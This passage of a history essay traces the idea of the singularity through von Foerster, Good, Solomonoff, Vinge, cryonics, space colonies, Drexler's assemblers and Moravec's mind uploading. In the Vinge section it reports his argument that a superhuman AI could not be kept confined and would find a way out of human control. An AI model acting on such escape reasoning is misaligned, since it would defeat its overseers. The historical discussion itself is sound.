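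Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. In the equation, better living conditions speed up growth, but families became smaller as countries became richer. The United Nations currently projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026).

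Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but hardly fair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) takes the paper to be tongue-in-cheek. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) draws on von Foerster's private papers and finds his intentions harder to pin down. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and never broke character. When *Science* sent him a joke letter that he mistook for an attack, he wrote a withering rebuttal and then had to revise it in a hurry.

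The paper has a better claim than Ulam's article to describing the first mathematically exact singularity in human history, and it calls the point where its curve reaches infinity an "interesting singularity". Its feedback loop also resembles an intelligence explosion, since more minds produce better technology, which supports more minds. Yet the curve, which had fitted nearly 2,000 years of data, failed about 35 years after publication because one link in the loop broke. Anyone who extrapolates a similar curve for machine intelligence has to explain why each link will hold.

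### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where they talked about whether machines could think. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good was already predicting an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He gave the argument its best-known form in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", his 1965 chapter in *Advances in Computers*. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs:

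1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, that includes machines better than itself.
4. Each new machine could do the same again, and the gains would not fade away before the machines were far ahead of people.
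5. An intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, criticised the argument for the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but denied that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

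One of Walsh's objections concerns step 3. He thinks advocates assume what they need to prove, that people are clever enough to build a machine clever enough to start the process. Good's definition answers part of this objection, because a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at design. But people might build such a machine by luck, or by training it on vast amounts of data, and understand it too poorly to give a better designer much to build on. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that people could probably extend the method they had used. For example, if they built a human-level machine by machine learning, they could soon improve the learning algorithm and get a better machine.

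Walsh replies that the ability to do a task well is different from the ability to improve at it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but it had not improved deep learning itself. That example is now out of date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve, an AI system that has proposed changes to algorithms used to train its own underlying language model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own software and tests the results on programming problems.

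The mathematician Klainerman nevertheless rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. He was writing after OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He doesn't dispute that machines can now do remarkable things, but he argues that people still set the objectives and direct the work. He compares self-improving AI to trying to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but reactions that succeed separately can fail when combined. He also asks how a machine that optimises a given objective could come up with a new framework such as general relativity, when nobody could have written down the objective in advance.

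Good's argument doesn't depend on new frameworks. An intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, and by Walsh's account the big gains in deep learning came largely from more data and bigger networks. The comparison with the cell is also imperfect, because chemists have no half-living cell to work on, whereas AI research is already under way and people can hand over its tasks one at a time. Klainerman's point about autonomy is stronger. AI already does a growing share of AI research, but if people must still take part in every round, the rounds can't become much shorter than the time those people need.

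Step 4 has attracted the most criticism, and Good did not defend it. Walsh points out that an AI system could improve itself forever without getting very far. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the system never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. This is the case where k is below 1 in Yudkowsky's sum. But the limit of two comes from the choice of one half. Suppose the first improvement adds 50 per cent and each later one is 99 per cent as large as the one before. The gains still shrink towards zero, but the machine approaches 51 times its original intelligence. Good's conclusion that machines would leave people far behind could then be true without any runaway. Nobody in 1965 had a way to measure the ratio between successive improvements.

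Walsh also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. That could cancel out even exponential gains in the machines. But computing has overcome similar obstacles before. Walsh notes that the number of calculations a computer can do with a given amount of energy doubled about every 19 months from the 1950s onwards, although chips became far harder to design.

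Physical laws and the theory of computation also limit what machines can do. For example, no machine can solve an undecidable problem, however fast it is. But neither can a person, and a machine does not need to solve every problem to surpass people. How far machines could surpass people depends on how far the limits lie above human intelligence. Walsh says there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is either near the limit or far below it.

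There is also no agreed scale for intelligence. Exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, as Walsh observes, so an "explosion" may depend on the choice of scale.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff avoided that problem by measuring the speed of research instead. Solomonoff had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985), he imagined a community of machines that matched human computer scientists at research and worked on making computers faster.

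Suppose intelligent machines need four years to double the speed of computers. They then move to the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes one. The doubling times keep halving, so the machines' speed reaches infinity after eight years, a date Solomonoff called the infinity point.

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and that nothing except thinking takes time. The second assumption is plainly too strong, because manufacturing the new computers also takes time. If it takes six months in every round, however fast the designers think, the doublings take 4½ years, 2½ years, 1½ years, 1 year and so on, approaching six months. Growth then becomes exponential and no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. Doubling every six months would still be very fast, so people might notice little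 difference at first.

### Vinge and the word "singularity"

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science, had reached his own version of the idea before Solomonoff's paper appeared. His novella *True Names* (1981) includes a runaway artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote an afterword to the novella. The University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future* quotes Minsky's warning there about programs "programmed to make themselves grow increasingly powerful".

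In a 2001 interview, Vinge recalled taking part in a 1982 panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. It occurred to him there that soon after machines reached human-level intelligence, the creative drive behind progress would no longer come from people, and the result would be in some sense unknowable. He called this the "technological singularity", which he said was his first use of the term. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints his account in its entry *Singularity*.

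The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Vinge first met at the conference, agreed with everything except the word "singularity". In the 2008 interview that Orban published, Vinge recalled that Moravec objected because the change would look smooth and intelligible to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec told him. The physics of black holes supports Moravec's objection, because a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the event horizon. Only outside observers lose sight of what happens next. Vinge kept the word, but by 2008 he conceded that the barrier might be moot if people became smarter as they approached it.

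The word "singularity" first appeared in print in this sense in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words by Vinge for *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. Vinge calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, so his metaphor came from physics, not from a growth curve. He also wrote that the singularity already troubled science fiction writers, because to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

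Ten years later Vinge wrote the longer paper that made the idea well known. He presented it on 30 or 31 March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored, and a slightly different version appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
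- A large computer network and its users together "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- People become so closely connected to computers that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it would be much easier than building a mind from nothing. He suggested modest projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Intelligence amplification also linked transhumanism to the singularity, because people who amplified their own intelligence could be among the superhuman beings.

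The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge predicted from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within 30 years. Charles Platt, a science fiction writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for 30 years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

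The timing was more uncertain than Vinge's range suggests. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the biggest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than scientists believed, so computers might fall short by a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap of 1,000 takes about 20 years and closing a gap of 10 billion takes about 66, which would put parity near 2058.

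Vinge was a mathematician, but he described growth loosely. He expected each generation of machines to create the next "on a still-shorter time scale", which describes hyperbolic growth, but he called the result "an exponential runaway". Walsh complains that many advocates argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. This objection barely affects Vinge's argument, because he fitted no curve and never claimed that anything would become infinite. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and said that without it the progress von Neumann had in mind would lead only to a glut of technical riches.

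Vinge also thought that Good had missed the most disturbing consequence. Such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He didn't believe that people could keep one locked up, either. He asked readers to imagine being confined by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, the readers would surely find a way out. He called a mind like this, human but very fast, weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Walsh later used the dog example to argue against the singularity, because faster chips alone don't make a machine more intelligent.

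### What Good and Vinge had read

Most of Good's chapter is about how the brain stores meaning and memory, and it builds on technical work, including the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons work together as units. Good acknowledged fiction in one place. Just after his proviso about keeping the machine under control, he called it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. It is not clear whether by "the point" he meant the explosion or the problem of control. Vinge quotes the proviso but replaces the remark about science fiction with an ellipsis.

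None of the 12 numbered references in Vinge's paper is fiction. They include works by Ulam and Good, books on future technology by Moravec and Drexler, and several works of biology. The only humanities scholar among their authors is the philosopher John Searle, whom Vinge cites as an opponent of machine intelligence. Turing, von Foerster, Solomonoff, Butler and Henry Adams do not appear in these references. A separate list of 18 "other sources" includes ten works of fiction by nine authors. At least five of the nine had degrees in science or mathematics, including the biochemist Isaac Asimov, the Nobel-winning physicist Hannes Alfvén (who wrote his novel under a pseudonym) and Vinge himself.

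Vinge may have formed the idea of the singularity some years before he found Ulam's sentence, and perhaps Good's chapter. In his interview in the Historical Dictionary, he said that when NASA asked him for a talk, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors". This suggests that the numbered references do not trace a chain of influence from von Neumann through Good to Vinge, though they look like one. He more likely worked out the idea in his fiction. The earliest of his stories on the list, "Bookworm, Run!", came out in March 1966 and is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer has amplified.

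Stapledon's *Star Maker*, which acknowledges the crystallographer Bernal, is also on the list. Some of Bernal's ideas from 1929 may therefore have reached Vinge through Stapledon's fiction, although Vinge does not mention Bernal.

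## How did space colonies and nanotechnology draw in engineers?

Good and Vinge described what superhuman machines might do, but not how to build them. People who hoped to escape death or leave the Earth could be more specific, because they could base calculations on biochemistry, rocketry and the strength of steel.

### Ettinger's case for freezing the dead

Robert Ettinger's path to cryonics fits the common account well, if pulp magazines count as humanities writing. Lepore reports in *The Iceman* that Ettinger dated his interest in immortality to 1931, when he was twelve and read Neil R. Jones's story "The Jameson Satellite". In the story, a professor's chilled body circles the Earth for millions of years until aliens revive him. In 1948 Ettinger published a story of his own, about a rich man who plans to be frozen and revived.

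Ettinger expected better-qualified scientists to take up the idea. By 1960 none had, according to *Historical Steps Toward the Scientific Conquest of Death* (2003), a history by a staff member of the cryonics organisation Alcor. Ettinger, who by then had master's degrees in physics and mathematics, sent a summary to a few hundred people listed in *Who's Who*. Hardly anyone responded, so he wrote *The Prospect of Immortality*, which Doubleday published in 1964.

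Ettinger's book joins "one established fact to one reasonable assumption", a line that bheater quotes in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* The fact is that a low enough temperature preserves a dead body indefinitely. The assumption is that medicine will eventually learn to repair almost any damage, including the damage from freezing. Ettinger concluded that people should start freezing the newly dead at once with whatever methods they had, because freezing could not leave the dead worse off and the bodies could stay frozen until doctors knew how to thaw them safely.

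In November 1966 Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, put this case to other physicists in the magazine *Physics Today*. Feinberg, in *Physics and Life Prolongation*, calculated how well cold preserves tissue. The rate of a chemical reaction depends on temperature roughly as follows:

rate ∝ exp(−E/RT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and E is the energy molecules need to react. Cooling from body temperature (310 K) to 80 K, close to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, slows a typical biological reaction by a factor of at least 10²⁰. A change that takes one second in a living body would take about three trillion years.

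The calculation therefore supports Ettinger's fact, but his assumption is much less certain because the calculation covers only storage, not the damage that freezing does. Feinberg's evidence came from animals that were only partly frozen or not frozen at all. Experimenters had cooled hamsters to about −2°C for up to an hour, until half of their body water froze, and about half of the animals recovered and lived out a normal life span. Rats cooled to just above freezing, with no detectable electrical activity in their brains, still remembered how to find food in a maze. This suggests that memory depends on lasting structures, which might survive freezing, although the rat experiment did not test that.

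Feinberg assumed as a general rule that people will eventually accomplish everything the known laws of science allow, and he set an upper limit of 200 years for anything they can already imagine. But the fact that physical law allows something doesn't mean that anyone will want to do it or pay for it.

Lepore reports that laboratory scientists generally expect a thawed corpse to be mush. That doesn't quite refute Ettinger, who was counting on future machines to repair the brain. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* quotes his description of "huge surgeon-machines" that might work on frozen brains for centuries, molecule by molecule where necessary, though he had no design for such a machine.

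Feinberg cites Ettinger's book, so Ettinger passed the argument to at least one physicist. But Feinberg also credits the biologist Jean Rostand and a short story by the physicist Leo Szilard. Evan Cooper, who founded the first society to promote freezing, independently made the same proposal in 1962, drawing on a Soviet play and a book by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics.

Few people acted on these ideas. Ettinger thought freezing might become standard practice within five years. In January 1967, a team in California froze James Bedford, the first cryonics patient preserved soon after death, but by 2003 only about 100 people had been frozen worldwide.

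### O'Neill's colonies and the limits to growth

In 1972 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists. Its computer model predicted ecological and economic collapse by the middle of the twenty-first century. In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray treats space colonies and nanotechnology as answers to that study.

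Gerard O'Neill, a particle physicist at Princeton, recalls in *The Colonization of Space* (1974) that he began his calculations in 1969, almost as a joke, as an exercise for the keenest students in an introductory physics course. The 1972 study therefore cannot have prompted them. His article cites the study only where he hopes that population growth will slow. The debate on limits probably gave O'Neill an audience and a better reason to continue, rather than the original idea.

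He proposed pairs of rotating cylinders, lined with alternating strips of land and window. Rotation would take the place of gravity. A person standing inside a cylinder of radius R that turns once every T seconds feels an acceleration of:

a = 4π²R/T²

The largest cylinders would have a radius of 3,200 metres and turn once every 114 seconds, producing an acceleration of 9.7 metres per second squared, nearly Earth's gravity. O'Neill planned to reach that size in four stages.

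| Model | Length | Radius | Population | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km | 100 m | 10,000 | 1988 |
| 2 | 3.2 km | 320 m | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1996 |
| 3 | 10 km | 1,000 m | 200,000 to 2 million | 2002 |
| 4 | 32 km | 3,200 m | 200,000 to 20 million | 2008 |

O'Neill cautiously assumed cables no stronger than engineers could have made from the steels of the 1920s. Weight was the harder problem, because even Model 1 came to 500,000 tons. At his assumed price of $425 a pound, lifting all of it from the Earth would have cost about $470 billion, or 14 times as much as the Apollo programme. He therefore planned to get 98 per cent of the mass from the Moon. Lifting a kilogram from there takes less than 5 per cent of the energy needed to lift it from the Earth. An electromagnetic launcher, later known as a mass driver, would throw the material into space.

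This reduced O'Neill's estimate to $30.7 billion, against $33 billion for Apollo. He had aimed for Apollo's cost from the start, so the match is less impressive than it looks. His price per pound also relied on reusable rockets with the engines of the coming space shuttle, and the shuttle never came close to that price.

The colonies would not have removed the limits to growth for good. O'Neill calculated that the asteroids contained enough material to house 20,000 times the population of 1974, but at the growth rate of the time, about 2 per cent a year, people would use it up in about 500 years. He suggested that the moons of the outer planets could provide for another 500. At the same growth rate, that would take 20,000 times as much material as the asteroids contained, or about eight times the volume of the Earth, and all those moons together are smaller than the Earth. O'Neill presented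 continued growth as a worst case and hoped it would slow long before then. If growth did continue, however, his figures would support the Club of Rome's earlier warning that technology without strict regulation would only delay the crisis.

J. D. Bernal had proposed settlements in space in 1929, but O'Neill did not mention him in the text or references of his article. O'Neill wrote that he had learned only in recent months of similar ideas by the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He also thought it curious that almost all science fiction writers had assumed people would live on planets. Bernal's ideas could have reached him through the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had lectured on Bernal's book in 1972 and whom O'Neill thanked for encouragement. O'Neill knew of Bernal by later in the 1970s, when he called one of his own designs a "Bernal sphere". On this evidence, he more likely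 discovered Bernal's work after making his first calculations than drew on it for them.

Other engineers soon built on the proposal. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), a technical review of solar power satellites, gives a section to "the O'Neill concept" and notes that several people had refined it. NASA and Stanford University sponsored workshops, and *Space Settlements: A Design Study* (1977) set out the engineering and economics of a habitat for 10,000 people. In *There is nowhere to go but up and out*, Chapman reviewed it together with O'Neill's book *The High Frontier*. By then O'Neill was stressing energy, and in *Space Colonies* (1976) he wanted the colonists to pay for their home by building satellites that would supply solar power to the Earth.

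NASA's funding did not last. *Premature Prophets*, Reason's review of McCray's book, recounts that Senator William Proxmire, who campaigned against government waste, objected to the studies. By the end of the 1980s, according to the review, most of the field's money and ideas had moved to lasers in space.

O'Neill's followers had meanwhile formed the L5 Society, named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could keep a stable position. Its founders, Keith and Carolyn Henson, were keen on science fiction and homemade pyrotechnics. By 1981 the society had 4,000 members, mostly educated white men. It attracted both the LSD advocate Timothy Leary and the conservative senator Barry Goldwater, but disputes over the commercial and military use of space then split the movement.

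### Drexler's path from space to molecules

Eric Drexler started in the space-colony movement. As Turney (2013) notes in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, Drexler wrote in his 1973 application to MIT that he wanted to study space colonies. Distillations' *A Future without Limits* adds that he helped O'Neill build a prototype mass driver and served on the L5 Society's board. Their collaboration establishes the link from O'Neill to Drexler without relying on a resemblance between their texts.

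Drexler was also designing solar sails, metal films so thin that sunlight could push them through space. The work led him to think about new ways of making things. He was following molecular biology at the same time, and it struck him that biologists were describing machines.

In 1981 he published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, from MIT's Space Systems Laboratory. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that engineers could reach atomic precision in three steps:

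1. They learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. They use these proteins as the parts of molecular machines. Cells already contain motors, bearings, cables and pumps made of molecules.
3. The protein machines build a second generation from tougher materials. These machines can work outside water and at extreme temperatures, so they can make a much wider range of structures.

Chemists could not predict how natural proteins fold, which was the obvious objection to step 1. Drexler replied that designers don't need to understand every natural protein, only enough to make some that work. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Nobody could find one by searching at random, but Drexler also explained how to improve the odds, for example by placing electrically charged and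 water-repelling groups where they would force a stable shape.

He was right about step 1. By 1988 chemists had designed a small protein from scratch that was far more stable than natural ones of its size, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Success at step 1 is only weak evidence for step 3, which requires machines unlike anything in a cell.

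The first reference in Drexler's 1981 paper is Richard Feynman's 1959 talk on miniaturisation. The citation shows that Drexler knew of the talk, but not that he got his idea from it. Feynman had suggested using machines to build smaller machines, whereas Drexler proposed building upwards from molecules. The other 16 references are all scientific or technical, and none is to Ettinger, although the paper discusses repairing frozen brain tissue.

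### The assembler and the frozen patient

Drexler presented the whole programme to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which sold more than 100,000 copies. Its central machine is the assembler. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. An assembler would work more like an industrial robot, holding a reactive molecule and pressing it against the exact spot where the designer wants a bond. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, follows instructions in a similar way but can make only proteins.

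Assemblers could also build copies of themselves. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk to life-extension enthusiasts at Lake Tahoe, Drexler (1985) said that one assembler could become a ton of them in about a day. *Engines of Creation* describes an assembler made of a million atoms. If these were carbon atoms, a ton would contain about 5 × 10²² assemblers, and reaching that number from one assembler would take about 75 doublings. Over a day, that allows about 19 minutes per doubling, about as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide.

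Cell repair machines would need computers small enough to fit inside a cell. Drexler proposed mechanical computers that would signal by moving carbon rods three ångströms wide. The wires on a chip of the period were about three microns wide, or 10,000 times wider than the rods. Shrinking every dimension by a factor of 10,000 makes the volume a trillion times smaller. By his estimate, a million processors like the one in an Apple Macintosh would fit in the volume of a human cell, so a useful computer would take up only a small part of the cell.

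In outline, the revival of a frozen patient would go like this:

1. Molecular machines remove the frozen tissue a thin layer at a time and record where the molecules are.
2. Computers identify the molecules and work out how the tissue was arranged before it froze. Ice pushes cell membranes apart, but the two sides of a synapse, the junction between nerve cells, have matching structures that should show which belonged together.
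3. The machines rebuild the tissue in its original arrangement, still frozen.
4. Doctors thaw the patient, whose tissue no longer has the damage caused by ice.

This turned Ettinger's surgeon-machines into a proposal that scientists could partly test. Nobody could build the machines, but a biologist with an electron microscope could check whether frozen brains keep the structures that step 2 requires. *Engines of Creation* argues that whether present freezing succeeds depends on what future medicine can reverse.

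Drexler told the Lake Tahoe audience that he had come across cryonics in college, partly through science fiction, and had decided its supporters were "probably a bunch of crazies". Years later he worked out that molecular machines could repair frozen tissue. He found *The Prospect of Immortality* in the MIT library only after that, and saw that Ettinger had already expected molecular repair. If his memory was accurate, he did not get the method from Ettinger's book. He may still have got the goal from cryonics, because he already knew that people hoped to revive the frozen dead. He may also have shaped the story to please his audience of cryonicists.

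### Arguing about machines nobody can build

Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. It uses known physical laws to work out what future machines could do, even if nobody yet has the tools to make them. Engineers who use it choose designs that are easy to analyse and leave wide safety margins, so that the real limits should lie beyond the calculated ones. O'Neill had reasoned similarly. He described his plan as an "existence proof" and expected others to find better designs.

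The 1981 paper argued mostly by analogy with cells and ordinary machines. *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book, supplied much more of the physics. One basic question is whether heat would shake a molecular arm too much for it to place an atom accurately. If the arm has stiffness s, the typical size of its vibration is:

x = √(kT/s)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would vibrate by about 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the arm could position an atom accurately enough. This refutes the objection that heat must make atomic positioning impossible. It doesn't show that the atom will form the intended bond, or how anyone would build the first arm.

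In 1981 Drexler went further and wrote that critics would have to show that one of his three steps was impossible, and that it was hard to see what general principle could rule any of them out. O'Neill's colonies broke no physical law either, but a project can still fail if many difficulties, each solvable at some price, together make it too slow or too expensive.

Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, compared forecasting to building a tall, slender tower of reasoning. If ten independent steps are each 90 per cent likely to succeed, the chance that all of them succeed is only 35 per cent. Minsky thought Drexler had dealt with this by supporting each important step in several ways. This helps less if the alternative routes share a weakness, such as a need for untried chemistry.

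At Lake Tahoe, Drexler explained that he emphasised proteins as a route to nanotechnology because existing molecular machines made the argument concrete and persuasive. He had noticed in 1982 that the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can position a needle to within a fraction of an atom's width, might offer engineers a shortcut. He kept quiet about it because he considered nanotechnology dangerous and wanted people to have more time to prepare.

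Exploratory engineering suits cryonics unusually well, because frozen patients can wait for the technology. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who developed Drexler's proposals for repair, argues that the repair machines could arrive at any time in the next few centuries and still save people frozen today. But the patients have to stay frozen until then, and calculations about molecules can't show whether they will. An early Californian group ran out of money and let nine of its patients thaw.

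### McCray's "visioneers"

McCray calls O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers", people who imagine an ambitious future, use their scientific or engineering training to design it in detail, and build networks of supporters among writers, politicians and business leaders. This approach gave both men more success with technical people than an essayist would have had. Students could check O'Neill's calculations for themselves, for example, or help build a mass driver.

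The study draws on archives and interviews. Documents from the time are especially useful. Drexler, for example, wrote his application to MIT before he had a reputation to protect. Interviews conducted decades later can fill gaps but are weaker evidence of who influenced whom. Drexler cited Feynman in his first paper on nanotechnology, so Reason's account of the book oversimplifies his case by saying that the visioneers "independently revived" ideas Dyson and Feynman had published years earlier.

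Turney finds the category of "visioneer" fuzzy, since O'Neill and Drexler had different careers and many other people could qualify. McCray also mentions Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of computer interfaces, but most of Engelbart's ideas are now in everyday use. A term that covers both him and the designer of an unbuilt space colony does little to explain why some projects succeed. McCray doesn't regard the others as simple failures. He told Leachman (2013), in *UC Santa Barbara History Professor's Book Elucidates, Celebrates 'Visioneers'*, that visioneers help set the boundaries of what might be possible and push mainstream scientists to respond.

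A book about two exceptional promoters is also poor evidence about engineers in general. The United States had more than a million engineers in 1981, so even if every member of the L5 Society had been an engineer, the society would have made up less than half of 1 per cent of the profession.

In his Lake Tahoe talk to cryonicists, Drexler recommended an "indirect approach" to selling cryonics. When he lectured to space enthusiasts, he talked about rockets, computers and economic growth, left out life extension, and then invited them to join a nanotechnology study group at MIT. At a later retreat in New Hampshire, he found that members had become "intellectually convinced immortalists, as a side effect". He said they had not come looking for a way to avoid death, yet some urged him to give the cryonics chapter of his book a more explicit title. The group was small and self-selected, and this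 account comes only from Drexler, who was arguing that his strategy worked.

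## How did mind uploading and machine successors enter AI and robotics?

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, writing programs to steer a vehicle by television camera. The computer took several minutes to process each picture, so testing a small change to the program could take hours. Moravec concluded that AI researchers' computers were far too slow for the job, and he later developed this complaint into a forecast about the future of the human race.

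In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Moravec estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than a brain. One method compared them with human vision. A PDP-10, the standard machine in the field, needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture of a million points. He reckoned that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second, which would make it 1.6 million times as fast. His other method, based on how often the brain's neurons can switch on and off, gave a similar gap.

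Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would then buy a machine as powerful as a brain. Fifteen years later, such a machine would cost no more than a pocket calculator. These machines would be cheaper to make and maintain than people, and they could improve their own design. Moravec expected people to live in O'Neill's space habitats for a while, but because robots need no air or gravity, communities with more machines would grow faster, and eventually "the ratio of people to machines approaches zero".

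In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he also considered whether people could stop developing technology. He argued that a country that stopped would lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners, and that if the whole species stopped, a plague or an asteroid would sooner or later destroy it. His argument leaves out the possibility that countries might agree on limits and enforce them, as they have done, imperfectly, with nuclear weapons.

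Good's 1965 argument centers on machines that design better machines, but it is unclear whether Moravec had read it. His 1976 essay has long lists of references on animal brains, processing power and electronics, but none for its section on the future.

### Moving a mind, layer by layer

Moravec did not want to be left behind by the machines. "For the egomaniacs among us", as he put it in 1976, there was a way to join them. He developed the idea over the next decade and gave it its best-known form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, describes the operation:

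1. The patient lies awake, with the skull anaesthetised, beside a computer as powerful as a brain. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, recording the chemistry and the signals passing between neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on part of the computer.
3. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue. The surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
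4. The patient presses a button that temporarily substitutes the program's signals for those of the tissue. There should be no noticeable difference.
5. The surgeon makes the substitution permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer.
6. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. The program wakes up in a new body.

The mind can then run a thousand times faster, travel between planets as a laser signal, and keep spare copies in case of accidents. It can also exchange memories with other minds. Moravec thought people would end up remembering mostly other people's experiences, and in 1976 he predicted "an incredibly potent community mind". Bernal had described much the same outcome in 1929, but Moravec's essay does not cite him.

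The gerontologist George Martin had proposed something similar before Moravec, suggesting in a biology journal in 1971 that people might preserve their brains until future computers could take over the contents. Fiction had several versions too. Moravec later praised the one in Vinge's *True Names*, in which a woman with dementia gradually replaces her failing abilities with computer routines. He can't have got the idea there, because the novella came out five years after his essay.

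### A person as a pattern

The operation saves the patient only if the program in the computer is the same person. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) contrasted body identity, the view that a person is the particular matter of a human body, with pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and the process going on in that matter and the rest is "mere jelly."

He tested the two views on the matter transmitter, a device from science fiction. It scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends the description to a receiver, which builds an exact duplicate from local atoms. The transmitter kills the traveller if body identity is right, but delivers the traveller safely if pattern identity is right. The philosopher Derek Parfit had used a very similar example in *Reasons and Persons* two years earlier.

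Moravec held that if there were two receivers, both duplicates would be the traveller at first but would become different people as their experiences diverged. In his view, destroying one immediately would lose nothing, but destroying one after a year would be murder. But if each duplicate is the traveller, they should be the same person as each other, and a year later they plainly aren't. Moravec partly accepted this, conceding that a backup copy holds a slightly different person, so restoring it after an accident would save most of the victim. That makes survival a matter of degree, which is a reasonable position but offers less than immortality.

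Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, raised a different objection when he reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He described the surgery as horrific and doubted that the button would protect the patient. He argued that the brain's workings are so subtle that a patient might not notice losing a small part of them. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, and awareness could fade away.

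The problem remains even if the simulation is perfect, because the button can test only behaviour. A perfect program sends the same signals to the mouth and hands as the tissue did, so the patient would report that nothing had changed whether or not any experience continued.

Penrose distinguished three positions on mind and computation:

- **Strong AI.** Consciousness arises from sufficiently elaborate computation, whatever physical object does the computing.
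- **Searle's position.** A computer could in principle simulate everything the brain does, but the simulation would not be conscious.
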